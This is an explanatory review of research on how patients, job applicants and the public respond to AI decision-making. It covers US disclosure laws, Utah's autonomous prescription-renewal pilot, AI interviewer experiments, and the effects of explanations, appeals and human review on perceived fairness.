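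Vetting and disclosure serve different purposes, so the most defensible policy combines them. Institutions should test every system, and clinicians should tell patients about any that make decisions on their own or substantially change the risks. For minor tools, a general notice and an honest answer to anyone who asks seem enough.

### Disclosure laws in force in 2026

Several US states have stopped waiting for courts to extend the old doctrine and have written specific rules:

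| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 (from January 2025) | Generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information | A notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider reviews the message first |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (from August 2025) | A therapist uses AI for support in a recorded or transcribed session | The patient's written consent; AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently |
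| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 (from September 2025) | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Disclosure to the patient, and the practitioner's review of records the AI creates |
| Texas, House Bill 149 (from January 2026) | A provider uses AI in a health service or treatment | Disclosure no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |

Texas law comes closest to requiring that every patient be told. California follows the second position, and its exemption has the weakness just described, since a hurried click may count as review. Only the Illinois law requires consent. In the other two states, disclosure gives a patient no new right to have a human decide instead, though she can still refuse the treatment. A later section covers the further rules in data protection law.

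### Autonomous prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's pilot in Utah uses AI to decide whether to renew real patients' prescriptions. A patient proves her identity online and photographs the bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The service costs $4, according to Medical Economics (2026), and patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit. The 191 permitted drugs include antidepressants and birth control but no controlled substances, and the AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

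The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients, before the questions begin, its name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this before going on. Doctronic must also notify patients about the programme, obtain their consent and offer a physician's review at any point.

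The required disclosures cover the nature of the service and the main alternative, but not the risks, which informed consent also requires. They omit the system's accuracy, whether a physician will check the patient's particular renewal, and the fact that Utah has excused the system from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. A reasonable patient taking a blood thinner, several of which are on the list, would probably want to know at least the first two.

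Doctronic could fairly answer that ordinary renewals involve even less discussion, since doctors often approve them without speaking to the patient. Its patients at least learn who is deciding. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that renewals are not so routine, because a patient's condition may have changed or a laboratory test may be overdue. If so, the poor standard of ordinary renewals is a reason to improve them rather than automate them.

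Physician oversight decreases as the pilot proceeds. Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does, and then only 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations, or 97% counting cases in which either the first or a second physician agreed. The higher figure overstates agreement because the second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only add agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, offers a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI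 as often as with each other.

Both figures measure agreement based on the information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about something important, the physician might have missed it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) encourages access to patients' health records, which could fill such gaps, but patients may decline. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

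The medical board's call for a suspension failed. The state answered in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The second reason will no longer apply once the next phase begins. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five specialists overseeing the programme in July was a doctor. Utah now has an advisory group on health care AI, whose members include clinicians and Mello.

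Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. Its agreement, signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies, including Doctronic, and the state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

Doctronic's co-founder says repeat use is "off the charts" but gives no figure. Many returning patients may still be using the service when the advance checks end. They will then be agreeing to let the AI decide instead of advise, and they may not realise it if the screens they click through look the same.

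## How do job applicants respond to being assessed by AI?

Employers can test people's reactions to AI in a way that courts cannot, because they interview thousands of people for similar jobs and can randomly assign some of them to an AI interviewer. The applicants in these experiments want real jobs, so they are subject to the decisions rather than observing them. In one experiment, most applicants who could choose between a human interviewer and an AI chose the AI. Another result seems to contradict this, because telling jobseekers that AI had matched them to a job cut participation by about a quarter.

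### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European firms. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications, received between March and June 2025, to three groups. About 60% were assigned to an AI that interviews by telephone, 20% to a human recruiter, and 20% to a choice between the two.

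Both kinds of interview took roughly 10 to 20 minutes and followed the same guide, which covered topics such as commuting, shift work, career goals and past jobs. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Recruiters made every hiring decision, using the recording, the transcript and the applicant's standardised test results.

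Applicants did slightly better after an AI interview, according to the detailed figures in Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version of the paper:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews raised job offers by 12% in relative terms. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that job starts and one-month retention both rose by 18% in the 2026 version. One likely reason is that the AI covered more of the interview guide, with a median of nine topics per interview compared with five for human interviewers, which gave recruiters more information.

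Applicants seemed about equally satisfied with AI and human interviewers. On a scale of 1 to 10, those interviewed by the AI rated their likelihood of recommending the company at 8.97 on average, and those interviewed by a human at 8.84, a difference small enough to be chance. The two groups also rated their interviews about equally fair. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). However, only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and applicants who disliked the AI enough to hang up may have been less likely to answer. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the call because they did not want to speak to an AI, and in another 7% the AI had technical problems.

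The experiment is good evidence that people will accept an AI as an interviewer, at least for this kind of job, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one as a decision-maker. Applicants knew that the AI would only ask questions and that a person would judge them, so it did even less than the advisers described earlier. An applicant may be happy to tell an AI which shifts she can work but still object if it rejects her.

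### Why did most applicants choose the AI?

Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied online and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the researchers think applicants may have seen the AI as more objective, liked a more standardised interview, or found it more convenient.

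Applicants may have chosen the AI for convenience, since it could interview them at any hour, including as soon as they received the invitation. Among online applicants who went on to start a job, the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 hours with a human. The average waits were 0.6 and 1.9 days, a wider gap because some people waited much longer for a recruiter. But recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted themselves, and the median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human. Applicants had no way of knowing this when they chose.

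Jabarian and Henkel suggest convenience as a reason but did not test it. To do so, they would have had to offer some applicants a human and an AI at the same hour. The share choosing the AI was lower among people who came in person, which fits the explanation because they were already at the office and had less to gain from flexible hours. But a recruiter asked these applicants which interviewer they wanted, and some may have felt awkward saying they preferred a machine. The AI had an advantage online because it telephoned applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked for a choice, and it is easier to continue with a caller than to wait for another one.

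Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them. People who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, so some may have hoped that a machine would be easier to impress. Because of this difference in scores, employers can treat the choice itself as information about ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains this drawback for applicants, and a later section discusses it.

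### When disclosure puts people off

By contrast, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower among people who learned that AI had matched them to a job than among those who learned that a human had, or who learned nothing about the source.

An earlier draft, Bana and Boudreau's *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (2023), describes how the experiment worked. The jobseekers were students at a US university that runs a platform for short, skilled projects. Each received an email recommending a project, with the recommendation attributed to the employer, to an AI, or to no source. Both attributions were truthful because the employer had chosen keywords and software had then searched students' LinkedIn profiles for them. Students counted as participating if they clicked a link in the email,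 which only about 8% did.

Students may have stayed away because they disliked AI, but they may also have been estimating their chances. Software can easily recommend a job to thousands of people, so students might expect more competition and a weaker match than when an employer has picked out a few names. The responses fit this explanation, since they varied with what students could be expected to believe about competition and match quality. The evidence on familiarity with AI is less clear. In the 2023 draft, students outside science and technology accounted for most of the drop, which looks more like unease with an unfamiliar technology. But the newer abstract reports that expectations and participation were most strongly linked among students with a technical background, which fits better with students estimating their chances.

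The two results can both be right because the participants faced different choices in different situations. The Philippine applicants had already applied for a job they wanted and had to choose between two ways of completing the next stage. The students had not applied for anything and lost little by ignoring an email. In the Philippines, the AI interviewer also collected information for a human who would decide, whereas the suggestion that the students were suitable came from the AI itself. The Philippine experiment began only after people had applied, so it could not measure how many would have stayed away if the job advertisement had mentioned AI.

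### Is it the AI, or the absence of a person?

Automated hiring often both has a machine judge applicants and removes the human interviewer. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Others were invited to a live video interview with a person. Most were invited to an *asynchronous* interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. This last group also learned from the invitation whether an AI or the hiring team would evaluate them.

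| Next step | Share of applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirm interest by clicking a link | 85% |
| Live interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

Within the recorded interviews, applicants who expected an AI to evaluate them were only about 3 percentage points less likely to finish than those who expected a human, and the difference could be due to chance. The real effect could also be 5 or 6 points, but that would still be far smaller than the 28-point gap between recorded and live interviews. The live group had only 94 people, but that gap is too large to be due to chance. Applicants were put off mainly by having to talk to a screen, whether an AI or a human would evaluate the recording.

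Applicants seem to have dropped out of recorded interviews both because they objected to how the employer was treating them and out of self-interest. The objection may fit the relational account of procedural justice, because an employer who sends a list of questions gives up none of its own time and so shows applicants little respect. Avery and colleagues looked for the reasons in a separate vignette experiment with 606 people who had suitable skills and said they would apply for the jobs. Those who imagined an invitation to a recorded interview rated the method as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for a live interview). They also guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, and so expected more competition. They did not think a recorded interview would take more effort. People who rated the method as less fair or expected more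 competition were less willing to finish the interview.

A low completion rate for AI interviews is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for human interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants whom employers invited to an AI interview completed it, but the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and many people might not give a human recruiter that much time either.

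In Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke's *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), by contrast, participants applied less often when a language model was involved in evaluating them, and the effect was stronger for women. They prepared written applications and decided whether to submit them under four arrangements, with evaluation by a human, a language model, or one of two combinations of them. The result may differ from Avery's because these participants considered all four arrangements, whereas Avery's applicants saw only one. As in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, being able to compare the options may change people's answers. Real applicants usually see one procedure, so experiments that present several may exaggerate how much the evaluator's identity affects whether people apply, though they may still be a better guide to what people want.

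### What job seekers would trade for a human

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make such comparisons in a conjoint experiment. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in six features: who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants was wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether the system offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent *bias audit* (a check for unequal treatment of different groups).

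Bansak and Paulson's earlier conjoint experiment also varied performance, but it asked people to judge decisions about others. Here respondents chose for themselves, although the choice was hypothetical and they could not reject both systems. The effects below are changes in the probability that respondents chose a system, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
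|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal available | +0.156 |
| Opt-out available | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation given | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

The job seekers surveyed chose 32% of the systems in which AI decided alone. Adding a human, with the two kinds of human involvement combined, raised the probability that they chose a system by 27.2 percentage points. This effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%.

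Respondents valued having AI screen applicants before a human decides almost as much as having a human decide every case, even though the AI still makes the decision for everyone it rejects. They may not have thought hard about what the human would do. Some may care about a human role for what it expresses, even if the human never reads their application. Others may have missed the difference, because the description read only "AI screens applicants first, human decides". An employer could therefore gain much of the appeal of human judgment without giving it to the applicants the AI rejects.

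### Do people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes?

The main purpose of the experiment was to test the instrumental account of procedural justice. An appeal is the clearest case. If its value lies in rescuing people whom the system wrongly rejected, it should be worth more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the effect of offering an appeal at different error rates:

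change in the appeal's value = (effect of an appeal at 30% wrongful rejections) − (effect at 10%) = +0.001

A change this close to zero does not by itself show that the value stayed the same, because an imprecise study can miss a real change. The researchers therefore used an *equivalence test*. Before looking at the data, they decided to treat any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and to conclude that the value had held steady only if the whole range of plausible changes fell inside that limit. For the appeal, the range (a 90% confidence interval) was −0.020 to +0.022, which would have passed even with a limit of 0.03. The opt-out, the bias audit and the explanation also passed with the 0.05 limit.

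A rough calculation shows how far this is from what a simple instrumental account predicts. Each percentage point off the rate of wrongful rejections raised a system's probability of being chosen by about 0.014. At that rate, an appeal that rescued every wrongly rejected applicant would be worth about 0.14 when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them and about 0.43 when it wrongly rejects 30%. Respondents valued the appeal at about 0.15 in both cases. (The calculation assumes that the trend continues below 10%, which the experiment did not test.)

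The result fits the relational account, on which an appeal is valuable because it shows that the applicant deserves a second look. But it does not establish that account, since the researchers did not measure whether respondents felt respected. A defender of the instrumental account could reply that people expect appeals to correct a smaller share of mistakes at a careless employer. Respondents were told that a human would look again after a rejection, but not how often the human would change the decision. If they assumed that an appeal would fix nearly every mistake at a careful employer and about a third at a careless one, they would have valued it equally in both cases for purely practical reasons.

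Another possibility is that respondents considered each feature separately, counting the advantages in each column of the table and giving an appeal the same credit whatever the error rate. Almost all of them noticed that the error rate varied, and it strongly affected their choices, but they may not have worked out what it implied for the value of an appeal. In a further experiment, researchers could tell respondents how often appeals succeed, or ask them what an appeal would do for them.

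Human involvement was the only feature that failed the equivalence test. Its effect was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%, so if anything it mattered less when the system made many mistakes. One would expect the opposite if people wanted a human mainly to catch errors. But the drop disappears under another standard statistical method, so the safer conclusion is only that the value of human involvement did not clearly rise with the error rate.

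Instrumental concerns still mattered to respondents, who cared about wrongful rejections as much as about having a human involved. Greater accuracy could also make up for the lack of an appeal when they chose between systems. But the experiment casts doubt on the idea that an employer could make appeals unnecessary in applicants' eyes by improving accuracy. Even at an error rate of 10%, the lowest tested, offering an appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 15 percentage points.

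### Being reduced to numbers

Respondents valued the bias audit least of all the features, although New York City's law on hiring software requires it. This may be because an audit can show that a system rejects men and women at similar rates but doesn't help an individual applicant whose résumé the system misread.

A related objection is that software reduces people to what it can count. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon called this *algorithmic reductionism* in a 2020 paper on personnel decisions, *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people do not always see a process that removes group bias as fair if it overlooks individual circumstances. For example, an applicant who took time off to nurse a parent may feel unfairly treated even if the software penalises everyone's career gaps equally. An audit does not address this complaint, which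 resembles uniqueness neglect in medicine.

Applicants may sincerely object to AI assessment even when it gives them higher scores. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same recorded interviews. The AI gave women and applicants from under-represented ethnic groups, most of them Black or Hispanic, higher scores than the recruiters did. Its scores were also much better than the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new job or a senior position a year later. This does not prove that the AI was the better judge, because people who find jobs do not necessarily do them well. But women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so the format put off some of the people whom AI scoring might have helped.

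### Applying without approving

Few studies of hiring measure perceived legitimacy directly. Wang and colleagues did so by asking people whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. The average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. The same people's average intention to apply to employers that use AI was 3.24, slightly above the midpoint.

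People who saw AI hiring as more legitimate were generally more willing to apply (a correlation of 0.65). The two questions measure different things, so a higher average on one does not mean that people apply to employers whose methods they reject, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Better evidence comes from the individuals whose answers conflicted. About 150 respondents, or 7.8%, rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 1 or 2 and their intention to apply at 4 or 5. They would accept a procedure they do not think the employer is entitled to use, like the accountant in the first section who applies because her rent is due. This group is small, but the count leaves out anyone who chose the midpoint on either question, and saying in a survey that you would not apply is different from turning down a real vacancy. Three-quarters of respondents said that an AI had already evaluated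 them, so avoiding such employers may not be easy. The survey had no question about why the 150 would apply anyway. The reason matters because someone who is not much bothered by a procedure she dislikes is in a different position from someone who has no other way to find work.

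## Which safeguards make AI decisions seem fairer, and can they mislead?

When people object to an AI decision-maker, the institution using it usually keeps the AI and adds a safeguard, such as a notice, an explanation, an appeal or a human reviewer. Job seekers say they value these safeguards, especially human involvement. But a safeguard can make a decision seem fairer without improving it, so evaluating one requires both fairness ratings and evidence of whether it corrects mistakes or gives the person affected something they can use.

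### Notice

Notifying people that software made a decision doesn't change the decision, but it allows them to ask questions, complain or go elsewhere.

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) compared notice with four other safeguards. In nine US surveys, each with 384 to 538 participants, people read short descriptions of decisions by companies. In most of the surveys, a computer program chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, hired staff or settled insurance claims. Participants moved a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

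When told only the type of decision, participants rated hiring and insurance decisions 47 points lower than choices of songs and advertisements. The difference shrank to 6.5 points in a survey that also described the outcome and a safeguard. Some of the unease about important decisions may therefore come from not knowing the outcome or what protection people have.

The table shows how each safeguard changed ratings compared with a notice:

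| What the company did | Outcome not stated | Outcome stated |
|---|---|---|
| Let people appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Paid for a yearly outside audit for bias | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Hired a professional to oversee the program | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| Assessed the program's impact | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Only the appeal scored higher than a simple notice in both surveys. The notice itself did not clearly help. Ratings averaged 25.5 in the survey that mentioned no safeguards and 18.6 in the one that added them without stating outcomes. This is weak evidence because different people took the two surveys, but hearing about an impact assessment may make people wonder what needed assessing.

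These ratings come closer to measuring perceived legitimacy than most fairness ratings. But participants may have taken "legitimate" to mean lawful, sensible or fair, and nobody asked them whether the company was entitled to decide.

### Explanations, including empty ones

An explanation can help a person spot a mistake, prepare an appeal or do better next time. How much it helps depends on what it contains. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions: refusing an asylum seeker a transfer to be near his sister, refusing a mother a day-care place, and deciding on a student's application for a master's degree. Each decision came in a letter that was either signed by an official or described the decision as fully automated. The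 letter also gave one of four kinds of reason, or none.

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. The last two columns show how much each kind of reason raised ratings across the three cases, compared with giving no reason:

| Reason | What the day-care letter said | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
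| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, distance from home and starting date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that the mother could have had a place if she had considered centres farther away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | The rule, and that the centres she chose had no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

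Giving reasons about the individual case raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones. When no reason was given, participants rated automated decisions about 0.58 points lower than human decisions. With a causal reason, the gap was 0.17. An automated decision with a causal reason also scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason. In the robot-court experiments, by contrast, most of the gap remained when the human and the algorithm had the same safeguards.

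A specific reason can improve decisions as well as ratings. If the mother had listed a fourth centre that the letter left out, she could point out the error. A counterfactual reason tells her what to do differently, but several counterfactuals are often true of the same decision, which gives the authority some room to choose what she hears. It could tell her that she should have looked farther away, when it is equally true that she would have had a place if the city had not closed a centre nearby.

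The empty reason gave her no information to check or act on, since public authorities must follow the applicable regulations anyway. Yet adding it to an automated decision offset about half of the penalty for automation, compared with a human decision given without a reason. In the university case, the empty reason did as well as the individual ones when a human had decided. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the fuller explanations in that case may have been too long.

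Other experiments have found similar effects. Ellen Langer and colleagues reported in 1978 that people let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier about as often for an empty reason (needing to make copies) as for a real one, if that person had only a few pages to copy. The empty reason did not help when the favour was bigger. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations for a system's food recommendations produced similar levels of trust to real ones, though the study had only 30 participants.

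The photocopier result suggests that empty reasons work best on people who have little at stake. A mother who has just lost a day-care place will probably read the letter more carefully than a survey participant would. If so, experiments on observers exaggerate how well an institution's empty explanations would work on the people affected by its decisions.

### Would people give up an explanation for accuracy?

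The most accurate AI systems are sometimes the hardest to explain, so an institution may have to choose between accuracy and explainability. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) examined this choice in seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They told participants that an AI is explainable if people can know and understand how it reaches its decisions.

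Participants thought this important, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. They thought so whether the system was 60% or 90% accurate. Whether the AI decided or only made recommendations also made no detectable difference.

The researchers then had participants choose a point on a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned further when the stakes were high, so people seem most willing to give up explanations in high-stakes cases, even though those are the cases where they value explanations most.

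The slider may have encouraged this answer, since a system that is never right is of little use, however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues also note that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive.

People who had longer to think gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors valued accuracy over explanations in health care. Elsewhere, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects. This makes sense because a rejected job applicant can use advice about her next application, while a patient mostly needs a correct diagnosis. The 36 jurors cannot represent the whole country, but their views are better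 evidence of considered opinion than ratings on a slider.

### Appeals

In Martin and Waldman's surveys, appeals helped most when the outcome was bad. Decisions with bad outcomes were rated −4.1 on average with no safeguard and 17.9 with an appeal. For good outcomes, the averages were 33.2 with no safeguard and 35.8 with an appeal, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome, since those who get a good one have no reason to appeal.

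Participants gave low ratings to decisions in which the program had relied partly on a person's race, even when the person could appeal. The average rating was −34.1 without an appeal and −31.9 with one. Ratings were just as low when the decision had favoured the person. This is reassuring, because it means that an appeal does not make people approve of just any decision. But the researchers told participants that the program had used race, which a real applicant would seldom find out.

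*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations, human oversight and appeals together. The 267 participants read that a bank had refused Kim's online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. In some versions Kim received an explanation, in some a human expert oversaw the process, and in some Kim could appeal.

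Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim better, and appeals made them think the procedure was fairer. Overall fairness ratings were more closely related to views of the procedure than to views of the information. However, appeals mainly raised agreement that Kim could get a mistake corrected, which is close to what having an appeal means.

Participants thought Kim had little say even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings of Kim's voice averaged −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. This suggests that an appeal does not fully replace being heard before the decision.

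The explanation also made no detectable difference to how much participants valued the appeal. They apparently gave the bank credit for an appeal even when Kim would have struggled to use it, not knowing the reason for the refusal. The study was small for detecting such combined effects, with about 45 people for each combination of explanation and appeal. But job seekers were similarly indifferent to error rates, valuing an appeal equally whether the rates were low or high.

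Whether appeals improve decisions depends on how many people use them and how often they succeed. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects half of those cases. Ninety people remain wrongly rejected. The employer could help them by using the successful appeals to find out what the software gets wrong, but an appeals process does not ensure that this happens.

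### A little control

Another way to make people more comfortable with an algorithm is to let them change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast how well US students had done in a standardised mathematics test, and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model they knew to be imperfect.

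Far more participants chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Those who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's forecasts helps those who would otherwise reject a good algorithm. If the model forecasts better than they do, they gain by using it, and a tight limit on their changes keeps them from making the forecasts much worse.

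The same finding also shows that a company can win acceptance by giving people very little control, since they are almost as content with a tiny adjustment as with a large one. For example, it might let recruiters move each applicant's score up or down by two points out of 100. This would change the outcome for few applicants, but the recruiters might well come to regard the interview list as their own.

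The applicants would also have no control. Decision subjects are sometimes given it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of research in this area, describes a 2019 experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when they could change how it had divided resources. This works when a group is sharing something and can agree on a change, but it would not work for job applicants, because they would all raise their own scores.

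### Human review

People react most favourably when a human makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) followed up the robot-court studies with two experiments on 7,651 people. Participants again judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say (the *hybrid* versions).

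The study also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, both with and without the algorithm's help, according to the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics' summary of an earlier version (ACLE, 2025).

Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human, as in the earlier studies. Adding a human removed this gap, even when the human barely examined the recommendation.

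Human review closed the gap completely among White participants and conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. An earlier version, summarised in the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), reported that Black participants rated hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. One possible reason is that people who already distrust human judges are less reassured by the addition of one. A court that relied on the average result could overlook the doubts of a group that makes up a disproportionate share of US prisoners.

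Chen and colleagues warn that courts could exploit people's indifference to how careful the review is. They call this *human-washing*, which means using nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. A court could keep an inaccurate sentencing algorithm, have a judge glance at each recommendation for a few seconds before signing it, and seem as fair to most of the public as a court in which judges do all the work.

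Participants may have had sensible reasons for their ratings. If each participant read only one version, those who read about the brief review had no thorough review to compare it with, and people shown both might object to the brief one. Participants may also have cared less about the review than about having a judge who is accountable for the sentence. But a judge who has not looked into a case cannot explain well why the sentence is right.

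The pattern extends beyond courts. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) studied police deployment, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated procedures highest when an official used an algorithm's prediction as additional information, and lowest when the procedure was fully automated. They did not seem to care much whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it.

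Two of the studies described above found no such benefit. A professional overseer did not raise ratings in Martin and Waldman's surveys, and Yurrita and colleagues found moderate evidence that human oversight had no effect on how fair the procedure seemed. If anything, participants in the loan study thought oversight made the bank slightly less consistent and more biased.

The human's role may explain the conflict. The judges in the hybrid courts made the decision, whereas the overseers at the bank and the other companies supervised a program that made it. Job seekers, too, strongly preferred systems whose description included "human decides". If this explanation is right, people care who makes the final decision, and a company can satisfy them by giving an employee formal authority that she has no time to use. But the studies also differed in size and subject, so a better test would describe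 the same bank twice and change only whether the employee oversees the decision or makes it.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Many governments require human oversight of the algorithms they use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, without good evidence that people can. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security, help agencies justify faulty tools, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the tools do harm.

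Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether review makes people more willing to use an algorithm and whether it makes the results more accurate. The 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them university students, predicted students' results in a mathematics test, the same task Dietvorst used. They chose to get predictions from an algorithm or another person, knowing both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction as it was, and others could change it.

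| | Prediction fixed | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that favoured the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentile points | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Letting participants make changes made the algorithm more popular but the results slightly less accurate. The participants were not experts, but this is still a poor result for a safeguard that is usually meant to improve decisions.

The participants changed 63% of the predictions, but often the wrong ones. They changed 60% of the predictions that were badly wrong (by at least 26 percentile points), compared with 64% of the others. They also made smaller changes to the badly wrong ones.

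The participants struggled because they knew the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm did. The worst errors were about students whose results did not match their profiles, and nothing in the profiles showed which students these were. Human review is more promising when the reviewer knows something that the system does not. A recruiter who has spoken to an applicant may know why she left her last job, but one who has seen only her score and résumé has little to add.

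AI can also mislead the reviewers who are supposed to check it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI. Incorrect support made their judgments worse, especially if they saw it before deciding for themselves. An institution could therefore ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's. But this takes about as long as deciding without AI, so an institution that adopted AI to save time has a reason not to.

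Better information may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people working with an AI made fairer parole decisions when they also received explanations about fairness. Some reviewers do exercise judgment, as Doctronic's physicians did in Utah.

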